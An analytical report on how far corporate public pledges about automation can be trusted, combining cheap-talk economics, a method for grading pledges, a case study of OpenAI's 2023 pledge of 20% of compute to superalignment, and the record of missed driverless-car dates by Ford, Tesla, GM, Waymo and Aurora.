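# How reliable are corporate public commitments about the pace and limits of automation

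## What companies pledge about automation and why others rely on it

In August 2016 the American carmaker Ford announced that it would have fully autonomous cars ready by 2021, at first for ride-hailing (Los Angeles Times, *In race to get driverless cars on the road, Ford speeds ahead*, 2016). Ford had no driverless cars in commercial service at the end of 2021. In October 2022 it withdrew its backing from Argo AI, which was developing the driving system, and took a pretax charge of $2.7 billion (Wessling, *Ford CEO gives insight into Argo AI’s shutdown*, 2022).

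Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people would otherwise do. Well before they automate, companies publicly state the year a service will open, the uses they will refuse, the tests they will run first, and what will happen to their staff. Such a statement is a pledge if the company has no legal duty to make it. Delivery dates in signed contracts and reports required by regulators are therefore not pledges, although a pledge can acquire legal consequences later.

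### Four kinds of pledge

A dated pledge is a promise to reach a stated level of automation by a stated time. Ford's web page *Looking Further* describes one such pledge, to have a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals in commercial operation in 2021 within geo-fenced areas (mapped zones that the car does not leave).

A limit is a pledge not to build, deploy or permit something, either at all or until some condition is met. OpenAI published an example, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November 2026. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's leaders wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

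A procedural pledge is a promise to test, report, fund something or submit to review. In September 2026, for example, Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to give independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

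A jobs assurance is a statement that automation will not replace a company's workers. For example, a warehouse operator might tell its staff that new robots will take over the heavy lifting but will not replace anyone.

OpenAI's post combines a limit with a procedure. At each successive capability threshold, developers would have to show that adequate safeguards were in place before continuing. But much of this is a proposal for what every leading lab should do, which is weaker than a promise about what OpenAI will do if the others decline. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal also leaves the exact threshold open.

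### Who acts on a pledge, and what they can lose

Investors buy shares partly on what a company says it will build, and they can lose money when it is wrong. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes how Eurotunnel, which runs the Channel Tunnel, told investors in 1987 that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The tunnel cost twice the forecast. The shares more than tripled in the first year and a half, then lost two thirds of their value, and later lost two thirds of what remained, which left anyone who had bought at the peak with about a ninth of their money.

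When a company pledges a limit, investors face the opposite danger, because a company that keeps its promise may grow more slowly than they hoped. This is one reason to compare what a company tells investors with what it tells the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company will host the outside evaluators but will not slow down on its own.

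Workers use a company's assurance about jobs to decide whether to stay, retrain or bargain now while they still have some leverage. If the assurance fails, they lose the job and the months in which they might have looked for another. They may not benefit even if the automation then disappoints. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports the research firm Forrester's claim that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI, and its forecast that employers will reverse half of those layoffs quietly, offshore or at lower wages. Neither figure singles out employers that had promised to keep their staff.

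A government can lose revenue as well as reputation. Germany relied on Toll Collect, a consortium that included DaimlerChrysler and Deutsche Telekom, to start charging heavy lorries on its motorways in January 2003. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, the developers were too optimistic about the software, the state lost €156 million a month, and tolling did not begin until 2005. Germany had a contract, which its transport minister cancelled, but a city that has planned its streets or bus routes around a promised driverless fleet usually has none. The company can leave, as Argo AI left Washington, DC, in July 2022, according to Wessling.

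National governments also rely on company pledges, and a legislature that waits on pledges that then fail loses years it could have used to legislate. In July 2023 the White House secured voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies, and more companies signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulation covering the same issues took effect. Soon after the announcement, Ee and O’Brien wrote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that it remained to be seen whether the commitments would be a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it.

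Rival firms may follow these pledges more closely than anyone else. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that, within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development. When Amodei made the promise about evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. A lab that slows down because it believes its competitors will too loses ground if they carry on. OpenAI also makes this argument, and says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, which put it at a competitive disadvantage.

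### Cheap talk or a binding commitment

Economists use the term cheap talk for communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable (Farrell 1987, *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*). On one view, most corporate pledges about automation fit this description. Suppose one company intends to open a driverless service in three years and another only wants to raise its share price. Announcing the service costs neither company anything, and both gain if people believe it. Both therefore make the announcement in much the same words, and a listener cannot tell from it which company means it.

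Studies of forecasts and voluntary codes have found similar conditions. In *Delusions of Success*, Flyvbjerg (2003) argues that executives have incentives to make overly optimistic forecasts and face only minor penalties for them, and that this is as true of private share offerings as of public works. Wang and colleagues make a similar complaint about voluntary measures agreed with governments. These carry no penalty for noncompliance and often no monitoring, so a company can get credit for announcing that it is taking part without changing anything it does.

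The other view is that companies can make public promises easily but suffer considerable harm if they break them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "costly signals" for statements or actions whose sender will suffer political, reputational or financial harm for backing down. Its brief on AI sorts these signals by when the sender bears the cost. A public commitment to test AI models "ties hands" because the company is harmed if it publicly backs down. Spending on a testing facility is a sunk cost, since the money is gone whether or not anyone believes the company. Companies pay for continuing verification in instalments. They pay for some other measures, such as developing models that people can interpret more easily, at the start but may recover the money over time.

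On this second view, several groups can hold a company to its promises. Customers who chose a supplier for its promises can go elsewhere. Employees who joined because of a promise can resign and say why. The September 2026 statements about slowing down came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the dangers of AI, though the sequence alone does not prove that the resignation caused them. Legislators can turn the wording of a pledge into a statute, which would bind the company to terms it helped write. Damage to a company's reputation acts more slowly, by making people less likely to believe its next promise.

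Reputation can hold a company to its pledges only if outsiders can monitor it accurately and the company is patient. *Conditional Recall* (2025), a paper on commitment devices, takes these two conditions from the older game theory of David Kreps and Robert Wilson. Outsiders cannot punish a breach they cannot see, and a company that expects to win or lose its market within two years has little reason to protect a reputation that would benefit it in ten. The same pledge can therefore constrain one firm but not another. Carmakers kept a voluntary pledge to fit automatic braking, for instance, while Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

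Even pure cheap talk has some value. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the assumption that talk is never credible and the assumption that it generally leads to efficient outcomes. Its value depends on how far the speaker's interests coincide with the listener's. A manufacturer that tells its parts supplier when a new robotic line will open wants the supplier to be ready on that day, so it has no reason to mislead. Rivals have fewer interests in common. In Farrell's model, firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one of them can use talk to reduce how often more than one enters, but they can't coordinate completely if their interests conflict even slightly. AI labs that announce a common slowdown are in a similar, though not identical, position, since they want some coordination but each would like the others to give up more.

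A model by the economist Kartik falls between the two views. It assumes that misrepresentation has some downside for the speaker, though not a prohibitive one. Speakers then exaggerate almost always, but their statements still carry information, and how much depends on how large the downside is. A listener who knows roughly how much companies inflate their claims can partly correct for it. This stops working at the top of the scale, where different speakers in the model send the same highest messages. When every firm in an industry describes its product as fully autonomous, or its safety work as the best there is, listeners can no longer use the description to tell which firms have something to back it up. The sensible response to most pledges is therefore to give them less weight, and the debate should be about how much less.

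### Why a sincere pledge can fail

Whether a pledge was sincere depends on what the company intended or knew when it made it, not on whether it later delivered. Honest pledges sometimes fail, and an insincere one can come true if events happen to make it profitable. People often confuse insincerity with failure to deliver, usually by treating a missed date as proof of a lie.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute bad forecasts to honest mistakes, deliberate misrepresentation and bad luck. Honest mistakes are larger than most people would guess. The main one is what psychologists call the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take even when we know that most similar tasks ran late. In one set of experiments, students near the end of their year gave estimates they considered realistic for finishing their theses. Even without investors to impress, they underestimated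 by an average of 22 days, taking 55 days to finish.

New technology seems to make estimates less accurate. The RAND Corporation studied 44 pioneering chemical plants owned by firms such as 3M, du Pont and Texaco, and found that construction cost more than twice the initial estimate. A year after start-up, about half of the plants were producing less than 75% of their intended output. Managers also kept underestimating the remaining cost at every later stage, because they started from the old estimate and adjusted it too little. A company's revised date for a driverless car or a robotic warehouse may likewise still be too early.

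Ford's explanations begin with the technology. Its chief executive, Jim Hackett, said in April 2019, "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles" (Bloomberg, *Ford CEO Tamps Down Expectations for First Autonomous Vehicles*). His successor, Jim Farley, said in 2022 that reliable low-cost sensors still did not exist, and that the industry had spent an estimated $100 billion or more on this level of autonomy and no one had found a profitable business model at scale.

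Ford set its 2021 deadline for autonomous vehicles under Mark Fields, then replaced him with Jim Hackett in May 2017. Within three months the company was reviewing the plan, as Meyer (2017) reported in *Ford CEO Hackett Sets Aside 2021 Autonomous Vehicle Deadline*. A new chief executive has less pride invested in a predecessor's deadline. But Hackett had been running Ford's self-driving unit, so he may have been more cautious because he knew the technology better.

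Competition can undo a sincere pledge in more than one way. Building a technology alone stops making sense if other firms look likely to sell it. When Ford gave up on Argo, Farley said "we won’t necessarily have to create that technology ourselves" (Fortune, 2022). According to Just Auto, Ford recalled that it had expected to bring the technology broadly to market by 2021, "but things have changed". A company that pledges to limit automation faces pressure from rivals that have not accepted the same limit. Wang and colleagues add that even well-meaning companies may struggle with a voluntary measure that only works if many firms act together, since such measures seldom move markets or reorganise supply chains.

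These explanations deserve consideration, but with some caution. Flyvbjerg and colleagues observe that managers typically blame poor outcomes on bad luck. If competition was already fierce when a company made its pledge, the company knew the risk and made the pledge anyway.

The company's motive makes little difference to someone who has already lost money or a job, but it matters a great deal for the next pledge. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) treats optimism as self-deception and strategic misrepresentation as lying, and notes that they need different remedies. An honest optimist will forecast better after looking at how similar projects turned out. A company that deliberately skews its forecasts already knows how those projects turned out, and responds only to transparency and penalties. Outsiders can rarely tell which of the two they are dealing with. The same work therefore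 recommends reference class forecasting, which uses the outcomes of comparable projects and doesn't require knowing the company's motive.

### The order of judgement

To judge a pledge, an assessor first restates it as a claim with a scope, a date and a test that an outsider could apply. This comes before looking at any outcomes, because someone who already knows them will be tempted to bend the claim to fit. The assessor then checks the record for the base rate, the share of comparable past pledges that companies kept. The next step is to find out who could enforce the pledge and what the company would lose by breaking it. After that, the assessor weighs the features that tend to predict whether a company keeps its word. Only then does the assessor decide how much to discount the pledge, because a number chosen earlier would mostly reflect how much the assessor likes the company.

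## How to turn a public statement into a claim that can be checked

Companies rarely word their pledges so that an outsider could check them. In July 2023, for instance, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to one line of safety research. More than three years later, people still disagree about what total the fifth referred to, who was supposed to receive it and by when. An assessor can settle many such questions, or at least list them, by working through six steps before looking at what the company did.

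### Restating the pledge

The first step is to save the original wording and its date, because companies edit their web pages without saying so. Two stored copies of OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contain the same pledge, but one advertises two kinds of research job and the other three. That difference is harmless, but a company could change a percentage just as easily. An archive makes such changes detectable. ConductAtlas' *Superalignment Research Commitment*, a record from a service that monitors company policies, gives the time of capture and a hash, a code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a word.

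Next, the assessor works out who is bound by the statement. The promise may come from a parent company, a subsidiary, a trade body or an executive speaking for the firm, and only the party that made it can break it. A call for industry-wide rules, like much of OpenAI's November 2026 post on superintelligence, does not yet bind anyone. It also helps to note who was supposed to benefit, since those people are the most likely to know what happened.

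The third step is to separate forecasts, targets and pledges, which companies often put in the same paragraph. A forecast is what the speaker expects to happen, a target is what the company will try to achieve, and a pledge is what the company states it will do. A company breaks its word only when it fails to keep a pledge, not when a forecast turns out wrong or it misses a target. The verb is usually the best guide ("we expect", "we aim", "we will"). It also helps to check whether the company controls the outcome, since it controls its own budget but not the date of a scientific breakthrough. If a company said "we will" and later describes the statement as an aspiration, the assessor should go by the original verb.

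The assessor then identifies the quantity, the baseline, the deadline and any condition. Suppose a retailer pledges to automate half of its warehouses by 2030. Half of the warehouses it owns today may be far fewer than half of those it will own in 2030, and "automate" could mean installing one robot arm or running a building without people. If the wording allows more than one reading, the assessor writes them all down, because choosing one at this point would decide the verdict in advance.

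Exit clauses come fifth. These are words, often only a few, that let a company set its pledge aside under stated conditions. In its May 2024 safety update, OpenAI wrote that it would not release a model that crossed the "Medium" risk threshold in its safety framework "until" safeguards had brought the score back to Medium. OpenAI could therefore release a model with more dangerous underlying abilities if it judged the safeguards good enough. The framework is OpenAI's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls the framework "a living document" and announces a revision that would refine the thresholds, so OpenAI could also change what "Medium" meant.

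Last, the assessor names the evidence that would show the company broke the pledge, says who holds it, and sets a date to check it. This step also establishes the pledge's verifiability, which is how far outsiders can tell whether the company kept it. A pledge about the number of driverless taxis on a street is more verifiable than one about how a company divides its computing power, which only the company can see.

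### A scale of seven outcomes

Suppose the same retailer pledges to retrain 1,000 warehouse workers by the end of 2027. Its pledge could end in any of these ways.

| Outcome | What happened to the retailer's pledge |
|---|---|
| Kept | It retrained 1,000 workers by the end of 2027. |
| Kept late | It reached 1,000 in 2029. |
| Kept in part | It retrained 300 and stopped. The assessor records the share, 30%. |
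| Weakened before it was tested | In 2026 it changed the pledge to *offering* training to 1,000 workers. |
| Openly dropped | In 2026 it announced that it was ending the programme. |
| Lapsed | It stopped mentioning the pledge and never reported a number. |
| Impossible to test | It declared success, but never defined retraining or released figures that anyone could check. |

A pledge has no outcome until its deadline passes, unless the company weakens or drops it before then. If the deadline has passed and the company still promises to deliver, the assessor records the pledge as overdue and notes how many months late it is. If the company sets a new date, the assessor grades the old and new dates separately. For example, each of Elon Musk's dates for driverless taxis needs its own grade.

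A plain yes or no lumps together outcomes that do very different damage, although it would be quicker and two assessors would probably agree on it more often. A worker who hears in 2026 that the retailer has ended its programme can look for training elsewhere, while one whose employer says nothing may wait another year. Companies can also game a yes or no easily. If the retailer switches to offering training and then sends out 1,000 invitations, an assessor who reads only the current web page will record a yes.

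If an assessor can rate pledges only as kept or broken, rating a vague pledge as kept rewards vagueness, and rating it as broken accuses the company without evidence. A third category for pledges too vague to check avoids both problems and shows how many of them a company has made.

Anyone calculating a base rate will still need a yes or no for each pledge. They can count only the pledges that companies kept on time, or include those kept late, as long as they say which. The seven outcomes need to be recorded first, because no one can recover them from a list of yeses and noes.

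### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. The team's goal was to find ways to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent, a problem known as superintelligence alignment. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, co-led the team.

The announcement contains a forecast, a target and a pledge. OpenAI forecast that superintelligence "could arrive this decade". Its target was to solve the core technical challenges of alignment in four years, though it warned that it was "not guaranteed to succeed". Its pledge was to devote 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to the problem, spread over four years. Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. According to a footnote, meeting the target would require OpenAI to convince the machine learning and safety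 community that it had solved the problem. The announcement gives no such test for the pledge, although the pledge was the only one of the three whose outcome OpenAI controlled.

Some of the terms are clear. The quantity is 20%, the baseline is the compute that OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023, and the deadline is July 2027. OpenAI attached no condition or exit clause. The baseline is slightly ambiguous, because "secured" might include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. The schedule and the recipient are much less clear.

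*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, cites a source who said OpenAI never explained to the team what schedule the 20% figure implied. It might have meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years with most of it in the last. These readings differ in total as well as in timing. If *C* is the computing that the July 2023 capacity could do in a year, 20% a year adds up to 0.8*C* by 2027, while 5% a year adds up to 0.2*C*. The third reading also adds up to 0.2*C*, but leaves between 14% and 17% of *C* for the final year.

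The recipient could be the Superalignment team, everyone at OpenAI working on superintelligence alignment, or all of the company's safety staff. The start of the announcement supports the first reading, because OpenAI said there that it was starting a team and dedicating the compute "to this effort". Later passages support the second, because OpenAI dedicated the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said that it expected many teams to contribute. The third has the least support, because OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, so the 20% was not for that kind of safety work.

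In July 2023, an assessor could have specified in advance what evidence to accept. The preferred evidence would be a figure from OpenAI for the compute it had spent on alignment. If OpenAI gave no figure, consistent accounts from several people who had asked for the compute would be enough.

OpenAI has not published a figure, but accounts of how much compute the team received began to appear within a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute secured as of July 2023. They said the team got far less through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips. The sources spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Five of them said the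 problems grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Another said the shortage had existed from the start, which would mean his removal did not cause it.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike's public criticism with a different view of safety research, which Kahn describes as putting much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical approaches to future ones. That is a reason to spend the compute elsewhere, but they did not say they were withdrawing the pledge.

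On 31 July 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to a group of senators that the company still upheld the commitment. He referred to compute that OpenAI "had secured", replaced the four years with a "multi-year period", and maintained that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company. The next day, in a post reproduced by NDTV, Altman promised at least 20% of "the computing resources" to "safety efforts across the entire company". He did not mention the July 2023 baseline or a deadline.

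In April 2026, The New Yorker published an estimate of the team's share in an article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, four people who worked on the team or closely with it said it actually got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The team's researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. According to the article, when Leike complained, the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told him the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told the magazine that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". If Murati was right, OpenAI was at best careless when it made the promise. That affects how far to trust its next promise, but it doesn't change the grade, which depends on what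 OpenAI did with the compute.

The 1–2% is a share of the company's compute, presumably while the team existed, so it doesn't translate directly into a share of the July 2023 amount. If OpenAI's compute had tripled since July 2023, 1–2% of it would equal 3–6% of the July 2023 amount. The team might then have been close to 5% a year, though still far below 20%. But it existed for only about ten months of the four years. The percentages below are rough estimates that allow for anything from no growth in compute to a tripling, and assume that the team's share held steady.

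| Who was to get the compute | Schedule | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Superalignment team | 20% each year | Kept in part: about 1–7% of the four-year total |
| The Superalignment team | 5% each year | Kept in part: about 4–26% of the four-year total |
| The Superalignment team | Mostly in the fourth year | Weakened before it was tested |
| Superintelligence alignment, in any team | A total by July 2027 | Weakened before it was tested |
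| All safety work | 20% or 5% each year | Impossible to test |
| All safety work | A total by July 2027 | No outcome yet |

The readings that divide the pledge into yearly instalments get a different grade because the first instalment was due on 5 July 2024, before OpenAI restated the pledge. "Kept in part" overstates delivery of 1% of a promise, so the share delivered has to appear beside the grade. If OpenAI meant to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, 1–2% at the start was on schedule. OpenAI then disbanded the team that was to receive the compute and widened the pledge's purpose before anyone could test the promise.

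The fourth row fits the original wording best. Kahn's sources described only one team, so they cannot rule out that others at OpenAI used a lot of compute on alignment. But by August 2024 the company was counting all safety work towards the 20%, which is an easier target than 20% for superintelligence alignment alone. By OpenAI's own account of what it meant, it has until July 2027 to meet the commitment. Outsiders will be able to grade the result only if OpenAI publishes a figure and explains what it counts as safety work.

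### Common errors

People often judge a company against a paraphrase of its commitment instead of the original wording. A news report carried by Nordot described OpenAI's "Medium" limit as a promise not to release any model that crossed that level, leaving out the clause that began with "until". Releasing a model that scored above Medium at first, but Medium after OpenAI added safeguards, would have kept the original pledge but broken the news report's version.

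The most common mistake in restating the compute pledge is to change what the 20% is a percentage of. Leike did this himself at the launch, when he wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount" in a tweet quoted by AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post wrote of 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which readers could take to include chips it had not yet bought. In a letter of 22 July 2024, five members of the US Senate asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment of 20% of "its computing resources", but the announcement cited in their footnote makes a narrower commitment. Quartz wrote of 20% of "its computing power". Tech Brew, summarising the New Yorker article, gave the 1–2% without saying what it was a percentage of.

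The difference matters because AI companies' computing capacity grows fast. If OpenAI's compute grows tenfold, a fifth of the July 2023 amount is only 2% of the new total. If OpenAI used exactly that amount, it would keep its pledge, but a critic using the looser wording would say it had fallen short by 90%. The looser wording can also lead readers to credit a company with a far bigger promise than it made.

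The same number can also appear in an unrelated context. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, OpenAI's new monitoring of its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute used by whatever it covers. That overhead is about a sixth of the total compute for the monitored work, which is only some of the company's work in 2026, and it is not evidence of what share of the 2023 compute went to alignment.

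A company's silence about a commitment is weak evidence that it has failed to keep it. On 21 May 2024, the day of Kahn's report, OpenAI published its list of ten safety practices, which did not include the compute pledge. An assessor who recorded the pledge as lapsed that day would have had to reverse the grade ten weeks later, when Kwon and Altman reaffirmed it. It is better to ask the company what it has done. Before publishing an assessment of companies' voluntary AI commitments, the Brennan Center for Justice (2025) asked them in writing what specific actions they had taken. Silence is stronger evidence when a company has received a written question and had a fair amount of time to answer.

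The opposite error is to accept a press release as proof of delivery. OpenAI's progress report of February 2025 covers the promises it made at the AI summits in Bletchley and Seoul. It lists testing partners, published research, grants and new committees, but doesn't state what share of compute went to safety. A reader could easily conclude from it that OpenAI was keeping all its safety promises. Repeating a pledge is even weaker evidence of delivery. In May 2026 ConductAtlas captured a page where OpenAI still said it had set up a Superalignment team and was "committing 20% of our compute" to solving superintelligence alignment. OpenAI had disbanded the team two years earlier.

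## Vehicles: missed dates for driverless cars and a kept pledge on automatic braking

Over ten years, companies have had a mostly poor record of meeting the dates they set for driverless vehicles. Ford, Tesla, General Motors (GM), Waymo and Aurora each missed the first prominent date they set. But carmakers kept one of the largest voluntary pledges about automation, which was to fit automatic brakes to nearly all new cars in the United States. Ford, Tesla and GM were among the companies that took part in that pledge.

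### What existed on the promised date

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. Many robotaxi services begin with an employee in the car who can step in if the software fails. In this report, that person is a safety driver if they sit at the wheel and a safety monitor if they sit elsewhere.

| Company and date of promise | What it promised | What existed on the promised date | What happened later |
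|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | Fully autonomous cars in 2021, at first for ride-hailing | No driverless service | Ford withdrew from Argo AI in October 2022 |
| Tesla, October 2016 | A car that drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such drive | Tesla promised the drive for 2018 |
| GM, November 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Test cars with safety drivers | Paid driverless rides began in June 2022; GM stopped funding them in December 2024 |
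| Waymo, March 2018 | A public driverless taxi service in 2018 | A small service near Phoenix with safety drivers | The public could ride without a driver from October 2020 |
| Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | None | About 1,300 in December 2026 |
| Aurora, July 2021 | Driverless trucks in commercial service in late 2023 | Test trucks with safety drivers | Driverless deliveries began in April 2025 |
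| Waymo, December 2024 | A public service in Miami in 2026 | The service opened in January 2026 | |
| Tesla, July 2025 | Robotaxis for half the US population by the end of 2025 | Two metropolitan areas, with staff in the cars | Seven areas in July 2026 |
| Tesla, October 2025 | Eight to ten metropolitan areas by the end of 2025 | Two | Seven in July 2026 |
| Tesla, October 2025 | No monitors in parts of Austin by the end of 2025 | Monitors on public rides | First public rides without them in January 2026 |

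Only one of these ten promises was kept on time, but that is not a reliable estimate of how often companies keep such promises. The table lists promises that attracted attention, and people remember spectacular failures better than services that opened on schedule. Half of the promises also came from one company, Tesla.

### Tesla's dates

On 19 October 2016 Tesla announced that every car it was making had the hardware for full self-driving (Fehrenbacher, 2016, *Tesla Says All New Cars Now Have Full Self-Driving Tech*). Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that after some software updates a car would be able to go from Los Angeles to New York with no human intervention, and that Tesla would demonstrate this in 2017. According to The Drive, Tesla confirmed when it published its 2017 results that the drive had not happened, and said it would do it in 2018.

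The claim about hardware had no date, so Tesla could go on making it. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet* (2016) reproduces the original post, titled "All Tesla Cars Being Produced Now Have Full Self-Driving Hardware". Nine years later, on Tesla's *Earnings call Q3 2025* (2025), Musk was still telling investors that millions of cars on the road would become fully self-driving "with a software update". The company's filings are more careful. A footnote in Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warns that the software it sells to car owners needs active supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous".

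Some owners of older Teslas want to know whether the company will replace their cars' computers. The question was among the five most popular from shareholders before the October 2026 earnings call, but Tesla skipped it, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026). On the same call, the company promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars for the following year. Its claims about self-driving have also led to legal action.

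The most ambitious date came from Musk, who told investors in April 2019 that Tesla would "for sure" have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla would send a software update to cars it had already sold, and their owners could rent them out. Musk said regulators would not approve the service everywhere and admitted that he was sometimes late. Tesla had no robotaxis on the road at the end of 2020. Its first paid rides began in June 2025 in Austin, Texas, with 10 to 12 cars and a human safety monitor in each.

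A month later Musk said robotaxis would probably be available to half the US population by the end of the year, if regulators agreed. By October, Longport noted, he had narrowed this target to eight to ten cities, with no safety drivers in some parts of Austin. In the previous section's terms, these were closer to forecasts than pledges, because of the "probably" and the condition about regulators. Those qualifications make it harder to accuse Tesla of breaking its word, but they didn't help investors who had counted on the cars.

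At the end of 2025 Tesla was carrying passengers in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. About 10 million people, or 3% of the US population, live in the two areas, and the service did not reach all of them. Regulation can explain only some of the gap between this and Tesla's target of reaching half the population in five months. Texas and Florida restrict autonomous vehicles less than most states do, but they have only about a sixth of the country's people, so Tesla knew when it set the date that it would need approval from many other states. In Austin, where it faced few legal obstacles, it still missed its target for removing the monitors, though only by about three weeks.

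### Tesla's fleet in late 2026

Progress was faster in 2026. Tesla gave its first public rides without monitors in Austin in January, using only a few cars. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) records the start of unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston in April, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa followed in July. That month Tesla described all six cities as "Ramping Unsupervised", which leaves unclear how many cars still had monitors. In the Bay Area, the seventh location, every car had a safety driver. By August the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors, according to Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

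The mileage also grew quickly. In July, Tesla's head of AI claimed a total of more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By late October, the fleet had driven 558,000 miles in a single week. Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week between April and June, seven times as many. Lambert (2026) reports both figures in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, a reply to Musk's remark that the race "was never a real contest". Musk was responding to a chart that covered only Austin and compared Tesla's best week with Waymo's spring average.

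The size of the fleet is less certain. On 2 December 2026 the website Robotaxi Tracker, which relies on public data and rider reports, counted more than 1,300 Tesla robotaxis (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). The total includes the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, which was operating in Austin and Dallas and was due to start in Miami on 10 December. Texas had 1,107 Cybercabs on its register in late November, but riders had seen only 518 of them (Hale (2026), *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). A registered car may be waiting for software, parked at the factory or not yet spotted, so registrations are a poor measure of the size of the service.

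A list of cities can also make a company's progress look greater than it is. Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* that when Tesla enlarged its Houston service area in October, the same tracker had identified only 34 driverless cars of the older Model Y type to cover it. Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026) had already reported passengers' complaints. Anyone who grades a promise to "launch" in a city should therefore decide beforehand how many cars, or how short a wait, would count as a launch.

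Tesla has now carried paying passengers with nobody else in the car, which many critics said it could not do. It did so several years late, and its 1,300 cars are 0.13% of the million it promised. In April 2026 Tesla seemed to push back its launches in five cities, and on the same day Musk said that robotaxis would reach a dozen states by the end of the year, according to Electrek (2026). That deadline is now close. The robotaxis were in three states in July, and at the start of December the vast majority were still in Texas and Florida.

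### GM, Waymo and Aurora

If only Tesla had missed its dates, the obvious explanation would be Musk. But more cautious executives missed theirs as well.

GM told investors in November 2017 that it would launch driverless taxis at scale in dense cities in 2019. Its subsidiary Cruise was then testing in San Francisco, which has steep hills and heavy traffic, and argued that learning to drive somewhere difficult would make other cities easy. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in June 2022, but with about 30 cars that ran only at night and in part of the city, it still fell short of what GM had described.

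Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, announced in March 2018 that it would open a driverless taxi service to the public that year. It had better grounds for confidence than anyone else, because it was already testing cars near Phoenix with nobody at the wheel. The service opened in December 2018, but only to a few hundred people who had taken part in earlier trials, and the cars had safety drivers. An assessor who recorded the pledge as "Waymo will launch a taxi service in 2018" would have counted it as kept, even though Waymo did not open a driverless service to the public until October 2020.

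Also in March 2018, Waymo and the carmaker Jaguar announced that they would build "up to" 20,000 electric cars for the service in the first two years of production. At the end of 2025, Waymo's whole fleet was about 3,000 cars across all models. But "up to 20,000" sets only a maximum, so building fewer would not break the promise.

Waymo's later promises were smaller, and it kept them more reliably. In December 2024 it said it would open in Miami in 2026, and it did so in January of that year. By then it had opened in several other cities and knew how long each stage took. By April 2026 it was in 11 cities, and Electrek noted that its cars ran with no one inside driving or directly supervising them.

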